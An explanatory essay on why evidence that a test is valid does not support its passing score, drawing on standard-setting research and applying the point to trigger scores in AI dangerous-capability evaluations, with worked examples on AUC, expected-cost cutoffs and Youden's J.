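# Confusing a valid test with a valid passing score

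## Tests, passing scores and what it means for each to be valid

A passing score, or cut score, is the point on a test's score scale where the decision changes. In a licensing exam, a candidate just above it gets the licence and a candidate just below it does not. Suppose an examining board writes a careful exam for electricians. Experienced electricians check the questions, and the scores agree well with supervisors' ratings of the same people at work. Testing specialists call an outcome outside the test, such as these ratings, a criterion. The board then sets the pass mark at 70% because that is the customary figure. It is now claiming both that the exam measures competence as an electrician and that 70% separates competent electricians from the rest. It has good evidence for the first claim but none for the second. People can mistake evidence for the first kind of claim for evidence for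 the second wherever a score decides something, from school-leaving exams to the tests AI developers use to check whether a new model is dangerous.

HumRRO's *Standard Setting for High Stakes Exams* describes a similar pattern among real credentialing bodies, which put substantial resources into developing a valid exam but may give less thought to how to use the score. HumRRO sells help with choosing passing scores, so it has an interest in presenting this neglect as common, and it gives no count of cases.

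### What the word "valid" applies to

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly publish the testing profession's rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Its chapter *Validity* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. A test's construct is what the test is meant to measure, such as mathematics achievement or depression. A test can miss part of its construct, as an anxiety test does if it records only bodily reactions. It can also measure something outside the construct, as a reading test does if students lose marks for poor writing.

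By this definition, a test has no validity of its own, and the chapter treats the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. The same mathematics exam might be used to place students in courses, award diplomas or decide university admissions, and each use needs its own support. In ordinary speech, people still use "a valid test" as shorthand for a test whose scores, on good evidence, reflect the construct.

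A pass mark adds the interpretation that people above it are good enough. Kane (1994), in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, argued that the validity of pass/fail decisions depends on whether the passing score is appropriate. He also distinguished the performance standard, which describes the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, from the passing score, which is a number on the scale. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, take up his account of how the two relate, in which the performance standard expresses the desired competence as an idea and the passing score turns that idea into a rule an examiner can apply. They add that many people still use the two terms as synonyms.

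Kane returned to the distinction in a 2002 article on lawyers' licensing exams for The Bar Examiner, using lifeguards as one of his examples. A lifeguard must be able to swim out some distance and swim back with an unconscious person. Hardly anyone would dispute this performance standard, but someone still has to decide how far, how fast and with how heavy a person. Those figures make up the passing score. Kane thought a vague standard was a more serious problem than an imprecise passing score. An examiner can tolerate some imprecision in the score if the standard is clear, but has no basis for choosing even an approximate score if it is not.

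A test, then, does not determine its own passing score. Zieky and Perie, two specialists at the testing company ETS, point out in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that a university may reasonably require a higher score on the same English test from graduate students of English than from graduate students of mathematics. Kane's article opens with a medical example from June 1998, when the US National Institutes of Health lowered the body mass index at which an adult counts as overweight, from 28 to 25 for someone five foot six tall. The change classified 29 million more Americans as overweight, although neither their weight nor the index itself had changed. The Institutes based the new cutoff on evidence linking higher weights to illness.

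### How a panel sets a passing score

Standard setting is the documented procedure a group uses to choose a cut score that represents a performance standard. Usually the group only recommends a score, and a licensing agency or education board accepts, adjusts or rejects it.

The usual procedure for multiple-choice licensing exams goes back to a suggestion Angoff made in 1971. Panellists picture a candidate who is only just competent, and for every question each of them estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages. If *J* panellists judge *n* questions, and panellist *j* gives question *i* the probability *p*<sub>ij</sub>, the passing score is (1/*J*) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>ij</sub>. On a four-question test with averages of 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, it is 2 correct answers. In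 the borderline-group method, panellists who know the candidates' work instead pick out those they judge to be right on the line between adequate and inadequate, and the median exam score of that group becomes the passing score.

Cizek's *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* (1996) works through a larger Angoff example, in which 13 judges rated ten questions in two rounds. Their final average was 73.8%, which means a passing score of 8 questions out of 10. The judges did not agree closely, with individual averages ranging from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second.

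Both methods have critics. A 1993 report of the US National Academy of Education called the Angoff procedure "fundamentally flawed" because panellists may be unable to form a steady picture of a hypothetical borderline candidate. Cizek replied that few researchers had tested the charge. Panellists who look for real borderline candidates instead may find too few, or may label people borderline when they simply do not know them well. Kane still preferred to start from actual performances, because practitioners are used to judging real work.

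Gene Glass, an education researcher, raised a more radical objection in 1978, arguing that every attempt to set a standard is either plainly arbitrary or rests on arbitrary premises. If so, a panel's 73.8% is no better than the electricians' 70%, and distinguishing a valid test from a valid passing score is pointless. Several of Glass's opponents agreed that setting a passing score involves judgement but denied that it has to be capricious. Kane took a middle position. If a job regularly involves lifting 50 pounds, requiring recruits to lift 50 pounds is not arbitrary. But no comparable fact fixes how much mathematics a school leaver needs, and Kane conceded that pass marks on graduation tests are arbitrary in the sense that nothing compels one level over another. How well a passing score can be supported therefore depends largely on whether it is based on a specific demand or risk.

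Such support cannot show that a passing score is the one correct number. Zieky and Perie hold that there is no "true" passing score for even a perfect panel to discover, and The Bar Examiner's *Standard Setting 101* likewise says that people set standards rather than discover them. Part of the reason is that every passing score trades one kind of mistake for another. Raising the score passes fewer incompetent candidates but fails more competent ones, and lowering it does the opposite. For airline pilots, Zieky and Perie think it is clearly worse to pass someone who deserves to fail. In most school exams, people disagree about which mistake does more harm, and research on the test questions cannot settle that disagreement.

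### From exams to dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Developers use the results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Their policies set a capability threshold, which is a written description of the capability that would call for those safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from the AI company Anthropic, written before the company's February 2026 policy rewrite. It is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In Kane's terms, this is a performance standard. It describes what level of capability is too high, without specifying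 a test or a score.

The counterpart of the cut score is the trigger score, the evaluation result that a developer treats as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define the capability thresholds at which misuse could occur and then "map them to some concrete, measurable score" on the evaluations. Examining boards do this mapping through standard setting.

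| In an exam | In a dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Construct, e.g. competence as an electrician | Construct, e.g. skill at troubleshooting virology experiments |
| Performance standard | Capability threshold |
| Cut score | Trigger score |
| Incompetent candidate who passes | Dangerous model that scores below the trigger (a miss) |
| Competent candidate who fails | Harmless model that scores above the trigger (a false alarm) |

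The parallel between exams and dangerous-capability evaluations has limits. A high exam score brings permission, while a high score on one of these evaluations brings restrictions. A borderline-group study also needs enough candidates whom experts already know to be borderline. Developers have few models to compare, and for the most serious harms they can't reasonably wait to see which models turn out to be just dangerous enough to qualify.

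Usage in AI is also looser. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a threshold for skill at finding software vulnerabilities could be a test score, a number of vulnerabilities found from a given list, "high-school level" performance, or a level beyond what attackers can already do. By Kane's division, the first two are cut scores and the last two are performance standards. A writer who calls all four "thresholds" can replace a description with a number without noticing that doing so needs evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises the Anthropic policy because only one of its thresholds was quantitative, and the company had not indicated how it would measure even that one.

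Developers often use an expert baseline or a measure of uplift in place of a formal procedure. An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same evaluation. If virologists average 40% on a set of hard questions about failed experiments, a developer may take 40% as its trigger. This is better justified than following custom, because it at least compares the model with skilled people. But the Anthropic threshold concerned what people with basic training could do with the model's help, which the virologists' average does not measure. Uplift is closer to this, since it measures how much better people do a task with the model than with a stated alternative, such as internet search alone. Someone still has to set the cutoff by deciding how much improvement is too much.

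### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

In a rule-out evaluation, developers conclude from a low enough score that the model lacks the capability of concern, while in a rule-in evaluation they conclude from a high enough score that the model has it. Shah and colleagues expect rule-out evaluations to be the typical use, with the developer arguing that the model needs no mitigations because it is not capable enough for misuse to be plausible.

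*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out such an argument for hacking. The developer starts from a route by which an attacker of a certain skill could do harm, picks proxies for the real tasks, and measures performance on them. The results should show that, even with the model's help, this attacker cannot do the tasks as well as an attacker from a higher skill tier. The passing score is therefore a human performance level, and the template also requires the developer to explain why the evaluation is sufficient evidence of inability.

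It is widely thought to be easier to rule out a dangerous capability than to prove one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology and still be unable to help a non-expert build a weapon. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove models dangerous. The review challenges this assumption by citing Miotti and Wasil, who would require developers to provide evidence that their models are safe.

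The asymmetry holds for an easy test with a low trigger, but it depends on where the trigger is set. Suppose a model scoring 60% could already guide a novice through the work. With a trigger at 80%, the developer would wrongly clear a model that scored 70%. To rule out the capability, the developer needs grounds for thinking that any model with it would score above the trigger. The trigger does not have to mark the exact point where danger begins, so it can be set below that point, though this would cause false alarms.

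This is why developers may leave a safety buffer, a gap between the trigger score and the higher score they expect from a model at the capability threshold. If they expect 60% at the threshold and set the trigger at 45%, the buffer is 15 points, and steadily improving models will reach the trigger while there is still time to prepare safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends something similar, with tests both at the critical level and within a margin of it. Similarly, Kane notes that fire services have a reason to hire recruits who exceed the minimum aerobic capacity for firefighting, because aerobic capacity declines with age. But researchers had estimated that minimum first. If the developer's 60% is a guess, a model that scores 45% may be 15 points short of the threshold or already past it.

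### The error, stated exactly

Someone confuses a valid test with a valid passing score when they have evidence that the test's scores reflect a construct, and conclude from that alone that a particular score marks the point at which a performance standard, or a capability threshold, is met. That conclusion also needs evidence connecting the score to the standard, and a judgement that the standard suits the decision.

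Pointing out the error is not a criticism of the test or an argument against having a cut. A board must grant or refuse a licence, and a developer must release a model with some set of safeguards, so both need one. Most importantly, the cut may still be in the right place. The 13 judges in Cizek's example arrived at 73.8%, less than four points from the customary 70. A board that had chosen 70 out of habit would have been close to its own experts' judgement, but it could not have known this without asking them.

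## Why evidence for a test does not support its passing score

Kane's 1994 article sets out what the electricians' board would have to show to defend its 70% passing score. Kane argues that a board that treats a pass as proof of competence assumes two things besides that scores reflect skill. The first is that the passing score corresponds to the performance standard, so that people who score above it probably meet the standard and people who score below it probably don't. The second is that the standard is reasonable for the decision at hand.

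Either assumption can be false even when the exam is excellent. An exam could rank every electrician in the country correctly by skill, and a pass mark of 70% could still let through people who can't wire a house safely. Or the pass mark could match its standard perfectly, but the standard could describe a master electrician when the licence covers only simple domestic repairs.

The board can use data to check whether the passing score matches the standard, by looking at how many people who scored in the high 60s and low 70s do adequate work. Data can also narrow the choice of standard, but someone still has to choose. Kane's 2002 article in The Bar Examiner gives the example of building codes in an earthquake zone. Engineers can measure the stresses that typical local earthquakes produce, which rules out many possible codes, but officials must then decide how much extra strength to require.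 A lawyers' licensing exam has no such stress to measure. Lawyers range from obviously deficient to masterful, and one may be good at tasks where another is weak. Even perfect knowledge of every candidate's skills would not settle where to draw the line, and Kane leaves that decision to the people responsible for policy.

Kane's 1994 article lists three kinds of support for a passing score: the fit between the standard-setting procedure and the purpose of the decision, the internal consistency of the results, and comparisons with outside criteria. A board that chose 70% by habit has no procedure to examine and no judges' estimates to compare. That leaves outside criteria, such as the supervisors' ratings. The board may think these ratings already support its passing score, but whether they do depends on how it analysed them.

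### Moving the passing score from 40 to 80

One way to check whether evidence supports a passing score is to imagine that the board moves the score from 40 to 80 while the questions, the candidates and their answers stay the same. Evidence that would not change can't support one score over the other. The first five rows of this table apply the check to the usual kinds of test evidence, which *Validity* describes, and the last three apply it to evidence that boards collect less often or use for other purposes.

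| Evidence | What the board might find | Different for a passing score of 40 and one of 80? |
|---|---|---|
| Content review | Experienced electricians agree that the questions cover the job | No |
| Response processes | Candidates reason about circuits instead of recalling a memorised routine | No |
| Internal structure | Answers to questions on the same skill go together | No |
| Correlation with related tests | Scores agree with those on another electrical exam | No |
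| Correlation with a criterion | Scores agree with supervisors' ratings | No |
| Measurement error near the passing score | Scores around 40 are precise and scores around 80 are not | Yes |
| Criterion results at each score | Most people who score 60 do adequate work, and most who score 50 do not | Yes |
| Pass rate | 95% of candidates reach 40 and 20% reach 80 | Yes |

In a content review, experts in the occupation sort the questions by area of work and judge whether the set represents the job. Their judgement doesn't depend on how many right answers earn a licence. If they find that the exam omits something the standard requires, such as fault-finding, that counts against every passing score equally.

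Suppose a 100-question exam contains ten questions so hard that everyone gets them wrong. The board replaces them with ten on the same topics that are so easy that everyone gets them right. Every score rises by exactly ten points. The candidates stay in the same order with the same gaps between them, so the exam's correlations with other exams and with supervisors' ratings don't change. In symbols, corr(*X* + 10, *Y*) = corr(*X*, *Y*), where *X* is the score on the old exam and *Y* is whatever the board compares it with. The usual coefficients of reliability don't change either. But a candidate who scores 70 on the new exam would have scored only 60 on the old one. Since these statistics are the same for both exams, they can't show that 70 is the right passing score.

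Even careful writers can omit the passing score when they list what needs evidence. *Validity* gives six examples of propositions that might need evidence when a school uses a mathematics test to judge readiness for an advanced course. They include that the course requires certain skills, that the test covers them, and that high scorers will do better in the course than low scorers. All six could be true no matter what passing score the school chose.

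The check can only rule evidence out. Pass rates, for example, change whenever the passing score does, and Kane notes that anyone who knows the distribution of scores can predict the pass rate exactly. A board that wants 60% of candidates to pass can find the score that does this, but it still won't know how many of those candidates are competent.

### Evidence that does bear on the passing score

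Every score contains some error, since the same candidate would do a little better or worse on another day or with other questions. The typical size of this error, called the standard error of measurement, can vary along the scale. An exam with mostly easy questions separates weak candidates from one another but gives strong candidates nearly identical scores, so it might work well with a passing score of 40 and badly with one of 80. *Establishing Performance Standards and Setting Cut-Scores* (Rogers and Ricker, 2006) lists criteria for judging standard-setting methods, one of which is that the standard error near the passing score should be close to zero.

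A board rarely gets that close. If the standard error is 4 points and the errors follow a normal curve, a candidate whose true level is 72 will score below 70 about three times in ten. The board can use this figure to judge how consistently it can apply its passing score, but not whether it chose the right one, because an exam can be very precise around a badly chosen score. Kane also quotes a 1980 warning from Lorrie Shepard, an education researcher. She wrote that a good test can validly separate people well above the standard from people well below it, but that pass/fail distinctions near the cutoff will have poor validity because people just above and just below it are almost the same.

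Criterion data can help a board set the passing score if the board analyses them score by score. A correlation between exam scores and supervisors' ratings reduces hundreds of pairs of numbers to one, which loses any information about where to put the passing score. The original pairs still contain that information, and Kane's follow-up article in The Bar Examiner describes a method that can extract it. Judges rate a set of the candidates' performances on a scale where, say, 5 means that a performance just meets the standard. A regression analysis then relates these ratings to scores on the whole exam, and the exam score that corresponds to a rating of 5 becomes the passing score. A board could analyse supervisors' ratings in the same way if it knew which rating counted as just adequate.

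This is real evidence for a passing score, but the board still has choices to make. Suppose the exam has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a just-adequate rating is one standard deviation above the average rating, and scores and ratings correlate at 0.5. If the board predicts scores from ratings, it finds that people with a just-adequate rating score 65 on average. If it predicts ratings from scores, it finds that people must score 80 before their average rating is just adequate. The same data therefore yield two passing scores. With a passing score of 65, people who just pass will on average fall short of the standard, while with 80, nearly everyone who just meets the standard will fail. The board has to decide which mistake is worse. Once it has put a number on how bad each one is, it can use a formula to find the best passing score.

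A better exam would bring the two answers closer together. With a correlation of 0.9 they would be about 69 and 71, and with a perfect correlation both would be 70. So the quality of a test affects how closely a board can locate its passing score, but only after someone has chosen a passing level on the criterion. In Kane's procedure, the judges do this when they decide which performances deserve a 5.

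A passing score can also be correct when test scores correlate only weakly with job performance. Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, points out that a strength test for firefighters may not predict performance among those already hired, because strength matters little once everyone has enough of it. A fire service with the right minimum could therefore find a correlation near zero, take it as evidence against the minimum, and abandon a requirement that was keeping people safe.

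Ordinary data about the questions can also help, if the people who set the passing score see them. Rogers and Ricker describe a minimum-competence exam on which only 30% to 50% of examinees answer each question correctly. Panellists who don't know this may think the questions are easier than they are and set an unrealistically high passing score. A panel can use these percentages to spot implausible estimates, though the percentages alone don't determine the right score.

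### Why a bad test undermines every passing score

Evidence that a test is invalid counts against every passing score a board might choose, even though evidence that the test is valid doesn't support any particular score. Suppose the electricians' exam measures only reading speed, and reading speed is unrelated to electrical skill. If 60% of candidates are competent, then about 60% of those who pass and about 60% of those who fail will be competent, whether the passing score is 40, 70 or 80. Kane's assumption that people above the passing score probably meet the standard and people below it probably don't is then false wherever the board sets the score.

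Few exams are this bad, and a flawed exam may still be good enough for a rough decision. An exam that measures partly skill and partly reading speed might identify the very weakest candidates. But no standard-setting panel, however careful, can find a score that separates competent from incompetent electricians if the scores don't reflect competence. So it makes sense for a board to examine the test first, but it is a mistake not to examine the passing score as well.

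### The objection that validity belongs to uses

Modern validity theory gives a reason to reject the phrase "a valid test with an unsupported passing score". Shepard describes how, between about 1920 and 1950, testers judged a test mainly by its correlation with some outside measure. One of them, Guilford, wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. Later theorists abandoned this view. Samuel Messick, whose 1989 definition Shepard treats as authoritative, made validity a judgement about how well evidence and theory support "inferences and actions based on test scores". Refusing someone a licence is such an action, so if nothing supports refusing licences to people who score 69, the exam was never valid for licensing. The mistake is then using an invalid test, rather than confusing a valid test with a valid passing score.

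The objection is right that "a valid test" is only shorthand, but the board is still mistaken even if we restate the electricians' case in the approved vocabulary. The board has evidence that scores reflect competence, but it acts as if it had evidence for its whole argument, including the 70% passing score. *Validity*, which adopts the unified view, warns that strong evidence for one part of an interpretation does not reduce the need for evidence for the other parts. For example, it says that predicting job performance well is ordinarily not enough to justify using an employment test.

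Shepard's leading example has the same structure. Some American schools gave children a readiness test and advised low scorers to spend an extra year in preschool or a special kindergarten. She argues that to support this advice, the schools would need to show that low-scoring children do better after the extra year than they would have done without it. A correlation between test scores and later school performance isn't enough. Studies of the extra year had found no academic benefit and some emotional harm, but people had not treated them as relevant to the validity of the tests. Lee Cronbach, another leading validity theorist, had asked for such evidence in 1971. More than twenty years later, schools were still making the mistake, despite a broader definition of validity.

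A board that confuses a valid test with a valid passing score can, in the looser vocabulary, present its exam as sound and its passing score as a detail still open to debate. Under Messick's unified view, the board has not yet validated the decision it is making about people's livelihoods, and this seems the fairer description.

A board that learns only that a use of a test is not valid doesn't know what to fix. If the questions are poor, the board should rewrite them, but better questions won't justify a passing score that has no support. For that, the board needs a standard-setting study or criterion data. Similarly, Rogers and Ricker separate performance standards from cut scores because the distinction helps researchers work out which validity questions to ask and which evidence to gather. Courts have also found a comparable separation useful, and have sometimes accepted a test while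 examining its passing score separately.

### What the *Standards* ask of a passing score

The testing profession's standards have treated passing scores separately for decades. Rogers and Ricker quote the 1985 edition, which called for standard errors of measurement at or near the cut score and for careful study of how reliable the resulting decisions are. The 1999 edition added guidelines on standard setting. Cizek and colleagues quote its statement that the validity of an interpretation may in some situations "hinge on the cut scores". For licensing exams, the 1999 edition made validity depend on whether the passing standard draws "a valid distinction between adequate and inadequate performance".

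The newest edition of the *Standards*, from 2014, asks testers to document the rationale and procedure behind each cut score and, where feasible, to use data relating scores to a relevant criterion when setting it. A board that uses 70% only out of custom would therefore have to say so in writing, where candidates and critics could see it. The *Standards* don't specify how much evidence is enough. That depends on the stakes, and *Validity* leaves it to professional judgement.

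*Validity* is more definite about who must supply the evidence. In its version of the kindergarten example, the test's developer must show that the scores indicate readiness, while the school district must evaluate its policy of using the test for admission. If the district claims that screening is best for the children, it might need evidence that those below the cut score benefit more from another placement. The same division would make sense in AI, where one organisation may write a dangerous-capability evaluation and another may choose its trigger score, in which case the first can't be expected to defend that score.

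These rules may soon change. In June 2024, the American Educational Research Association announced the members of a committee to revise the 2014 edition. At the association's 2026 meeting, a joint session with NCME invited comments on major changes proposed for the chapters on workplace testing, credentialing and education.

### What AI researchers ask about benchmarks

AI researchers have borrowed the idea of construct validity to examine benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks they use to score and compare models. In the largest such review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts assessed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They recorded whether each article defined what its benchmark was meant to measure, where the tasks came from, how answers were scored and whether the article defended the benchmark's validity. About 78% of the articles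 gave a definition, 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Neither the experts' questionnaire nor the checklist that Bean and colleagues recommend to benchmark designers contains a question about cut scores or any other score at which someone should make a decision. The nearest item on the questionnaire is whether an article compares models with people, and about a third did. Like the virologists' average, a human baseline would still have to be linked to the capability of concern. Another item covers whether the article compares benchmark results with results in more realistic settings. Only 23 articles did, although another 119 benchmarks were already realistic. Such a comparison could support a trigger score if the researchers reported it for each score.

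The review reasonably leaves out cut scores, because researchers use most benchmarks to compare models or track progress, and they don't need cut scores for that. It also covers only conference articles, so it can miss evaluations that AI companies publish. But its explanation of construct validity shows how easily a reader could mistake a valid test for a valid passing score. If a benchmark is a valid measure of intelligence, Bean and colleagues write, "a model which does well is in some sense 'intelligent'". This is harmless for comparing two models, but a developer deciding whether to add safeguards needs to know what score is high enough to call for them, and could complete every item on the checklist without finding out.

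Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested construct validity statistically by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks that measure different things should agree less. But safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same concept often agreed only weakly, and benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability. The accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

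That last result would be a problem for any cut score on BBQ accuracy. A developer who required 90% for release might be screening models for reasoning ability instead of bias, and changing the requirement to 80% or 95% wouldn't help. Better results would have strengthened the case for the benchmarks, but not for any particular cut score. The main analysis by Desai and colleagues compares the order in which benchmarks rank models. Adding ten points to every model's score on one benchmark would leave that order the same, but any cut score on that benchmark would have to rise by ten points to keep its meaning.

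## What accuracy statistics leave undecided

Like a correlation, the area under the ROC curve summarizes a test's accuracy over the whole range of scores, so it can't show where to set the cut score. A developer could calculate the best cut score if it also knew how common dangerous models are and how much worse it is to miss one than to restrict a harmless one. AI developers haven't agreed on a figure for either.

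### Correlation and the area under the ROC curve

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, describe how American law schools combine college grades and an admissions test score into an index that predicts first-year grades. The University of Virginia added two variables to its index, which raised the correlation with first-year grades from 0.41 to 0.48. Each school still has to choose the index score above which it admits applicants by default, and more selective schools choose higher scores.

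The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well a test separates two groups, such as harmless and dangerous models. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would have an AUC of 1. A radiologist with an AUC of 0.75, shown one mammogram from a woman with cancer and one from a woman without, correctly identifies the one from the woman with cancer 75% of the time.

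Engineers developed the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve in radar research. For every possible cut, it plots the share of dangerous cases above the cut against the share of harmless cases above it. Changing the cut selects a different point on the same curve, so the area under the curve stays the same.

Even a perfect AUC doesn't show where to set the cut, because adding ten points to every score would leave the AUC unchanged, just as it would a correlation. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, recommends the AUC for the early stages of developing a test, when nobody needs a cut yet.

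### One evaluation, three cuts

In an invented example, harmless models score 50 on average on a dangerous-capability evaluation, and dangerous models score 65. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The AUC is then Φ(15 / (10√2)), or about 0.86, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. That would be a respectable result. In one study that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists with a statistical aid reached 0.87 at telling malignant breast lesions from benign ones.

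| Trigger score | Misses (dangerous models below it) | False alarms (harmless models above it) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.7% | 50% | 0.86 |
| 57.5 | 22.7% | 22.7% | 0.86 |
| 65 | 50% | 6.7% | 0.86 |

A developer that reported only the AUC could be missing one in fifteen dangerous models or half of them. The correlation between score and danger doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it is about 0.4 in all three rows if one model in ten is dangerous.

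Something like this happened with early blood tests for HIV. Swets and colleagues reproduce data on three widely used tests, two of which had an AUC of 0.97. At the cutoffs their manufacturers chose, one caught 95% of infected samples and wrongly flagged 17% of uninfected ones, while the other caught 92% and wrongly flagged 5%. Swets and colleagues could find no published reason for either cutoff, and found it hard to imagine a good reason for approving both tests for the same settings.

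### The cut with the lowest expected cost

Let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Each cost is the difference between getting that kind of case wrong and getting it right. If the developer sets its trigger at *c*, the expected cost per model is

*p* × *M* × Φ((*c* − 65)/10) + (1 − *p*) × *F* × [1 − Φ((*c* − 50)/10)]

The left-hand term is the cost of misses, which grows as the trigger rises. The right-hand term is the cost of false alarms, which shrinks. Raising the trigger slightly is worthwhile as long as it saves more in false alarms than it adds in misses. The two effects balance at the score where

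*f*<sub>D</sub>(*c*) / *f*<sub>H</sub>(*c*) = (1 − *p*) × *F* / (*p* × *M*)

Here *f*<sub>D</sub> and *f*<sub>H</sub> are the heights of the curves for dangerous and harmless models. Their ratio, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical a score is of dangerous models than of harmless ones. Swets and colleagues give this condition in a general form, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954 for detecting electronic signals.

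For two normal curves with the same spread, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference in means, times the distance of *c* from the midpoint, divided by the variance. In the example this is 15 × (*c* − 57.5) / 100. Solving for *c* gives

best cut = midpoint + (variance / difference in means) × ln[(1 − *p*) × *F* / (*p* × *M*)]

or 57.5 + 6.67 × ln[(1 − *p*) × *F* / (*p* × *M*)]. Suppose the developer tests 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

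| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best cut | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 72 | 76 | 12 |
| 9 times as much | 57.5 | 23 | 204 |
| 20 times as much | 52 | 10 | 372 |

The best cut in the top row lets through 76 of the 100 dangerous models. Lowering the trigger to 57.5 would catch about 54 more of them but flag 192 more harmless ones, which is worse overall if flagging a harmless model is as bad as missing a dangerous one. Anyone who finds the top row unacceptable is objecting to that assumption.

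The rarity of a problem is often a reason to require stronger evidence before reporting it, while the harm from missing it is a reason to accept weaker evidence. A missed crack in an aeroplane wing can kill the passengers, so an inspector has reason to report a crack on slight evidence. But cracks are very rare, and inspectors who did this would ground an unworkable number of sound planes. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. Some technicians raised almost no false alarms, while others raised them on nearly every sound specimen. Swets and colleagues knew of no published response to this finding.

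Manufacturers of HIV tests chose their cutoffs for screening donated blood, and the cutoffs stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates per 100,000 people ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the harm from each kind of error had been the same in both groups, the likelihood ratio at the best cutoff would have been about 3,000 for the donors and about 1 for the clinic visitors. The tests could therefore have been equally accurate in both groups and still have needed very different cutoffs.

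### Rules that look neutral

Instead of estimating how serious each kind of error is, many researchers use a rule that picks the cut from the data. One rule maximises the number of correct decisions. Another maximises Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. J is the share of dangerous cases caught plus the share of harmless cases cleared, minus 1, so maximising it minimises the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. *Hit Selection Using SSMD-Based Machine Learning Performance Metrics in High-Throughput Screening Assays* (2026) proves that if scores in both groups follow normal curves with equal spread, the two error rates are equal at the cut that maximises J. In the invented example, this cut is 57.5.

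*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) uses J to set its thresholds "automatically", on the grounds that setting them by hand would be slow and prone to bias. The rule prevents researchers from picking the thresholds that make their results look best. But it also replaces their judgement about how to weigh the two errors with a fixed weighting, which may not suit the decision.

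J gives equal weight to the two error rates, which is different from giving equal weight to a miss and a false alarm. If one model in ten is dangerous, then among 1,000 models, one percentage point of the miss rate is one model, while one percentage point of the false-alarm rate is nine. Weighting those points equally therefore treats one miss as being as bad as nine false alarms. Smits proves that, in general, J weights a miss (1 − *p*)/*p* times as heavily as a false alarm, where *p* is the proportion of cases that are positive. If one model in a hundred were dangerous, the weight would be 99. Smits shows that the two errors count equally only when half the cases are positive, although Youden wrote that his index assumes they are equally undesirable. Smits's example is a doctor testing for lung cancer, which is more common in men. If she chose cutoffs by J, she would be valuing a missed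 cancer differently in men and in women, and it's hard to see why she would want to.

Running the same calculation backwards for other rules shows how heavily each kind of error would have to count for each rule to choose the best cut. The last column of this table gives the results for the invented example, in which one model in ten is dangerous.

| Rule | Cut | Misses | False alarms | Number of false alarms as bad as one miss |
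|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the most correct decisions | 72 | 76% | 1% | 1 |
| Hold false alarms to 5% | 66 | 56% | 5% | 2.4 |
| Maximise J | 57.5 | 23% | 23% | 9 |
| Hold misses to 5% | 49 | 5% | 56% | 34 |

Holding one error rate to a chosen level is no more neutral than the other rules, but it makes the choice easier to see. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-written text, compares a cut that maximises J with one that holds the rate of false alarms, where a person's writing is mistaken for a machine's, to a set level. A school that wanted to accuse no more than one honest student in a hundred could set that limit directly, but it could not choose the false-alarm rate if it picked the cut by maximising J.

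Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, used J to set a cut in an evaluation of AI agents that fix software bugs. They call it a Lucky Pass when an agent finds a fix that passes the tests after a lot of blind trial and error. To find such cases, they scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for how orderly it was. On a pilot set of 278 attempts, a cut of 46.4 maximised J for telling successful attempts from failed ones. They rounded this up to 47 and applied it to a second, related score, counting any successful attempt below 47 as lucky. By this standard, 122 of 1,136 successes were lucky, and the rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models.

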